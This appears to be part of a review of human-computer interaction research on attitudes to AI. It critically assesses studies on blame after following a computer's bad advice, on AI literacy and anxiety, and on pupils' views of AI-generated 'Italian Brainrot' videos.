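None of these projects built one version with users and another without them to compare the two, so it is harder to say whether involving users was worth the effort. It seems to have been in the SMARTER pilot, where five sessions of about 90 minutes led the team to reorder the rules and write two sets of phrases. The teachers did not decide what to build, so this was user testing rather than co-design. Leonardi and colleagues' community process gave people far more say and must have taken far more work. The best justification for it may be that people should have a say in technology meant for them, even if the technology turns out no better.

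Even after the pilot and the redesign, fewer than half of the teachers' abstract rules were correct on average, so a teacher with a class to run might reasonably go back to pencil and paper.

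## How people respond to AI advice and AI-generated content

In most of i3's projects, researchers gave people a device and watched what they did with it, but in part of its work on AI, the unit asks people what they think. Participants have imagined following a computer's bad advice, rated their own knowledge and fears, and described the AI-made videos they watch. Their answers are evidence about attitudes, feelings and reported habits, but provide little evidence of how well people make decisions with a working AI system.

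### Blame for a bad choice

People who regret following advice can blame the adviser or themselves. In *Following wrong suggestions*, Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019) asked whether self-blame, or how responsible a person feels for a choice that turned out badly, depends on whether the adviser is a human or a computer.

They recruited 85 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each person one of two stories. In both, your smartphone has stopped working and you go to a shop planning to buy a model called the XY10. In one story you explain your preferences to a clerk, who suggests the WLx at the same price. In the other you enter your preferences into an "algorithm-based website", which makes the same suggestion. In both stories you buy the WLx and later realise that the XY10 would have suited you better.

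Participants then rated their responsibility, regret, disappointment and guilt on ten-point scales, once for the choice and once for its result. They then read about the same choice a year later and answered again. The researchers expected the computer's advice to produce less regret, guilt and responsibility but more disappointment, partly because people might expect a machine to be more accurate.

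Only responsibility for the choice seemed to depend on the adviser:

| | Average after clerk's advice | Average after computer's advice | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First story | 8.4 | 6.6 | 0.09 |
| A year later | 8.1 | 6.4 | 0.04 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the adviser had no effect. Regret, disappointment and guilt did not differ significantly. Beretta and colleagues call the effect on responsibility "rather strong" and warn that people may make riskier choices when a computer advises them.

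The evidence for this gap of almost two points is weak, though the gap would be large if real. Beretta and colleagues analysed only 38 of the 85 recruits. They removed four who left questions unanswered, four who failed consistency checks, 13 who took too long, and 26 who gave inconsistent answers about whether they were sorry about what had happened and whether they were satisfied with it. Removing these 26 is the biggest problem, because they answered after reading about the adviser. If the clerk's story led more people, or different people, to answer inconsistently than the computer's story did, the remaining groups differed in more than their adviser.

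Asking eight questions twice also gave the study sixteen chances to find an effect. If the adviser had no effect and the sixteen tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or about 56%. The real probability is probably lower because each person's answers tend to be correlated, but a single p-value of 0.04 is still weak evidence. The second story isn't a replication, because the same people answered about the same phone.

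Even a real difference between responses to the clerk and the website might have come from the clerk's role as a seller. A clerk may want to sell a particular phone, and a customer who knows this may feel foolish for having listened. Beretta and colleagues mention that participants might have suspected the clerk of hidden intentions. An independent human expert would have made a fairer comparison with the website.

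Answers also varied much more after the computer's advice, with a standard deviation of 3.2 in the first story, compared with 1.6 after the clerk's. Perhaps some people shifted the blame to the computer and others didn't. But the clerk group's average was 8.4 on a ten-point scale, which left little room for higher answers and would by itself reduce the variation in that group.

### A larger study with a human expert

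In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska recruited 366 people through social media and analysed responses from 212, most of them young and well educated. Each participant imagined buying airline tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares, with advice from either a human expert or an AI algorithm. Every decision turned out badly. Half the participants had followed advice that proved wrong, and the rest had rejected advice that proved right.

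The type of adviser had no overall effect on regret or disappointment, which matches Beretta and colleagues' findings for those emotions. The study did not test self-blame separately. Its regret score averaged two answers, one about wishing the choice had been different and one about feeling responsible, and these were not strongly correlated.

The regret score still gives some indirect evidence. In the first phone story, self-blame was 1.8 points lower after computer advice on a scale from 1 to 10, or a fifth of the range. An equivalent fall on Stachowicz and Idzikowska's five-point scale would be 0.8 points, which would lower the regret score by 0.4 if the other answer stayed the same. But among people who had followed bad advice, the score was slightly higher after the algorithm's advice (4.10) than after the expert's (3.96), a difference that could easily be chance. Self-blame could have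 fallen as much as in the phone study only if people also wished much more strongly that they had chosen differently. This seems unlikely, so the phone study probably overstated any general effect, though the effect might still exist for shop clerks.

Participants were somewhat more willing to use a human expert again than an algorithm (3.00 versus 2.71 on the five-point scale). Among those who had followed bad advice, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. Willingness differed far more by whether the advice had been right, averaging 3.75 when it was right and 1.95 when it was wrong. However, participants had always rejected the right advice, so the study cannot separate the effect of the advice being right from the effect of having rejected it.

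Neither study supports the warning about risky choices, because the stories specified what participants had done instead of letting them choose. To test the warning, researchers would have to let people make real choices with money at stake and see whether they take more risks on a computer's advice than on the same advice from a person.

### Knowing about AI, fearing it and accepting it

Schiavo, Businaro and Zancanaro (2024), in *Comprehension, apprehension, and acceptance*, studied attitudes to AI more generally, using 313 valid responses to an anonymous survey. They examined how acceptance of AI relates to AI literacy and AI anxiety. AI literacy here meant people's own ratings of how well they understood AI and could use it. AI anxiety includes worry about having to learn to use AI and about its effects on society.

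The survey also drew on the technology acceptance model, a standard theory that people's attitude to a technology depends largely on how useful and easy to use they think it is. People who rated their literacy higher tended to see AI as easier to use and more useful, and to be more accepting of it. Anxiety was associated with slightly lower acceptance.

Schiavo and colleagues also concluded that anxiety partly mediates the effect of literacy on acceptance. Higher literacy is associated with lower anxiety, and lower anxiety with greater acceptance, which explains some of the link between literacy and acceptance.

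Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers measure literacy, anxiety and acceptance on ten-point scales and find that people who score one point higher on literacy score half a point lower on anxiety. Among people with equal literacy, each extra point of anxiety goes with 0.2 points less acceptance. Through anxiety, each extra point of literacy is therefore associated with −0.5 × −0.2 = 0.1 points more acceptance. Among people with equal anxiety, each extra point of literacy goes with 0.3 points more acceptance. The total is 0.4 points, a quarter of which runs through anxiety. The mediation is partial because the other 0.3 remains when anxiety is held constant.

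Schiavo and colleagues describe the direct effect of anxiety on acceptance as minimal, yet say that anxiety plays a significant role as a mediator. The strength of a mediated effect is the product of its two links, so if one link is weak, the whole effect is weak unless the other link is very strong. "Significant" therefore probably means that the researchers could detect the mediated effect statistically. It doesn't follow that reducing people's anxiety would change their acceptance of AI much.

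A survey taken at one time also cannot show that literacy causes acceptance. People who already like AI may use it more, learn more about it and stop worrying. Or people who are comfortable with technology in general may rate themselves as knowledgeable, feel calm and welcome AI, without any of these causing the others. Mediation analysis cannot show which of these explanations is correct. In the three-part example, a model in which acceptance affects anxiety, and anxiety affects literacy, would fit the correlations exactly as well as the original.

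An experiment could test this better by offering an AI course to a random half of a group and measuring everyone's anxiety and acceptance some months later. This would show whether the course changed acceptance. Showing that it did so by reducing anxiety would be harder, because the course might also change how useful people think AI is.

Self-ratings are another difficulty. Chinese middle-school pupils interviewed for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) were asked to explain how AI works, but could describe only what it does, such as chatting or answering questions. The study suggests that teenagers who have only used AI may overrate their understanding of it in questionnaires. Adults may do the same, in which case the Trento survey partly measured respondents' confidence.

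This might help to explain why other researchers have found the opposite relationship. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) used data from several countries and six further studies, and found that people who know less about AI are typically more receptive to it. They attribute this to a greater tendency to see AI as magical. Differences in fear of AI's impact on humanity did not explain the result, which is evidence against anxiety playing a large role.

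The two results could both be right if confidence makes AI more attractive while knowledge makes it seem less magical. A survey could check this by testing what people know about AI as well as asking them to rate their own knowledge. "Acceptance" is also a very general term. In the persuasion experiments, people's disapproval of persuasion by machines did not predict how they judged particular cases, and someone who accepts AI in general might still refuse to let it choose their medicine.

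### Ballerina Cappuccina in the classroom

In *Talking About Brainrot*, Schiavo and Andrao (2026) asked pupils about Italian Brainrot, a trend that spread in early 2025. "Brainrot" is slang for the mental decline supposedly caused by consuming too much trivial online content, and for the content itself. Italian Brainrot consists of AI-generated pictures of absurd creatures with mock-Italian names and synthetic voices, of which Ballerina Cappuccina and Tralalero Tralala are among the best known. Many pupils said they liked the videos because they were strange or made no sense, which fits incongruity theory.

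In May 2025, 89 pupils aged 12 to 14 filled in a paper questionnaire at schools in the province of Trento, just before a lesson about AI. All but two had heard of Italian Brainrot, and 54 said they knew it well. On average, they could name almost eight characters. Of the 87 who knew of it, 63 said the videos amused them. Nineteen had tried to make their own, and eight had succeeded.

Eighty pupils said that AI had been used to make the videos, one said it had not and five did not know. When asked which parts AI had made, 64 chose the images and 39 the voices, but only six chose the narrated text. Schiavo and Andrao did not establish how each video was made, so the pupils may have failed to recognise AI-written text, or they may have been right because people wrote much of it.

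The 80 correct answers are not good evidence that pupils can recognise AI-generated content in general, because Italian Brainrot is hard to mistake for ordinary film and is known partly for being AI-generated. A proper test would mix real clips with AI-generated ones, including some realistic fakes, and count both the fakes that pupils miss and the real clips they wrongly call fake.

Pupils gave conflicting answers about talking to adults. When asked whom they had talked to about the videos, 77 named only other young people, and eight also named adults. Later, 48 said they had talked to an adult about the videos at some point, and in another answer 30 said they had tried to explain one to an adult.

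The wording of the questions probably explains much of this. People asked whom they talked to are likely to list their usual companions and may forget an occasional mention to an adult. Schiavo and Andrao rely on the first answer when they say that pupils discuss the videos almost exclusively with one another. It would be safer to say that pupils talk about them mainly with other young people, and that about half have mentioned them to an adult at least once.

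They also suggest that pupils who dislike the videos tend not to discuss them with adults, and so may miss a chance to get support. None of the eighteen pupils who reported only negative feelings was among the eight who named adults, but with only eight pupils in that group, this would happen by chance about one time in seven.

### What the teachers thought

In September 2025, Schiavo and Andrao put three questions to 87 teachers from the same province who were attending a training course on AI and ethics. Only 11 had heard of Italian Brainrot, and six of those did not know what it meant. The researchers then showed the teachers one video and compared their stated reactions with those that pupils expected from adults.

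| Reaction | Pupils who said adults usually react this way | Teachers who reacted this way |
|---|---|---|
| Does not understand | 51 | 23 |
| Waste of time | 35 | 25 |
| Funny | 11 | 4 |
| Curious to know more | 6 | 45 |

Pupils may not be underestimating adults' curiosity, because these teachers had volunteered for a course on AI and answered during a lecture about it, while the pupils were describing adults in general, including parents. The researchers had also chosen a clip with no violence or swearing. Of the 44 Italian Brainrot videos that pupils named and the researchers analysed, 11 had explicit language or violent themes, and more than half of the pupils named Tralalero Tralala, which had both. Teachers might have been less curious about that video.

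The teachers' low familiarity with the trend is more convincing, because the researchers asked about it before showing the clip. People who sign up for a course on AI are also, if anything, more likely than their colleagues to have heard of it.

### Pupils' ideas of what AI is

i3 has also collected data from many more pupils through Sparkle, a project funded by Italy's Fondo per la Repubblica Digitale to encourage reflection on the ethics of technology. According to an interview, FBK's *Margherita Andrao* (2026), the project's activities involved 51 middle-school classes in Veneto and Trentino, with nearly 900 pupils. The researchers asked what the pupils knew about AI, what emotions they associated with it, and what attracted or frightened them.

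In the first analyses, many pupils assumed that anything digital was AI, while others thought AI meant only tools like ChatGPT. Pupils who think only chatbots are AI might not realise that AI also helps choose the next video they see, and those who think everything digital is AI will find it hard to understand warnings about what is specific to AI.

Andrao also said in the interview that adolescents are quite capable of identifying AI-generated products, and gave Brainrot as the example. The example is weaker evidence of this ability because pupils who make the first mistake, thinking that everything digital is AI, would identify a Brainrot video correctly but would also say that AI made a cartoon drawn by hand on a tablet.

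These findings are preliminary. Andrao and colleagues presented them in April 2026 at *Developmentally Safe Generative AI Environments for Youth*, a workshop at CHI, a leading conference on HCI. The organisers invited position papers of one or two pages and promised only a light review. FBK gives no figures for how common each misunderstanding was. The full analysis, with nearly 900 pupils, should be able to provide them and perhaps show how they vary with age.

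### Opinions of AI and results with AI

Asking people about AI is a good way to find out what to teach them or why they avoid a tool, but a poor way to find out whether the tool helps them, even when they have used it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a trial by Becker and colleagues (2025) in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to speed up their work by 24%. Afterwards they believed the tools had sped it up by about 20%, when they had actually taken 19% longer. AI coding tools have improved a great deal since then, but there is no obvious reason why people should have become better at judging their own speed.

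The same paper tests students' beliefs in a way i3 could copy. After a test, students estimate how many questions they got right and how many they would have got right in the experiment's other condition. The researchers can then compare the students' estimate of the benefit with the measured benefit.

Studies of AI advice should measure whether people follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In an invented example, an adviser recommends one of two phones and is right 80 times out of 100. A shopper who always follows the advice chooses well 80 times. A second shopper rejects it 20 times at random, which usually means rejecting good advice, and chooses well only 68 times. A third also rejects it 20 times, but the advice was wrong in 15 of those cases, so this shopper chooses well 90 times.

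The second and third shoppers follow the advice equally often and might answer a survey about trust or acceptance identically, but one makes far better decisions. A study could easily adapt Beretta and colleagues' phone scenario to test for this difference. Participants would choose between real phones for a described customer and receive advice that was sometimes wrong. The researchers would count the good choices before asking participants how responsible they felt.

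Andrao's smart-home studies came closer to such a test because they compared the code a working language model wrote with what people meant. The SMARTER experiment also measured performance, but it did not involve AI advice.
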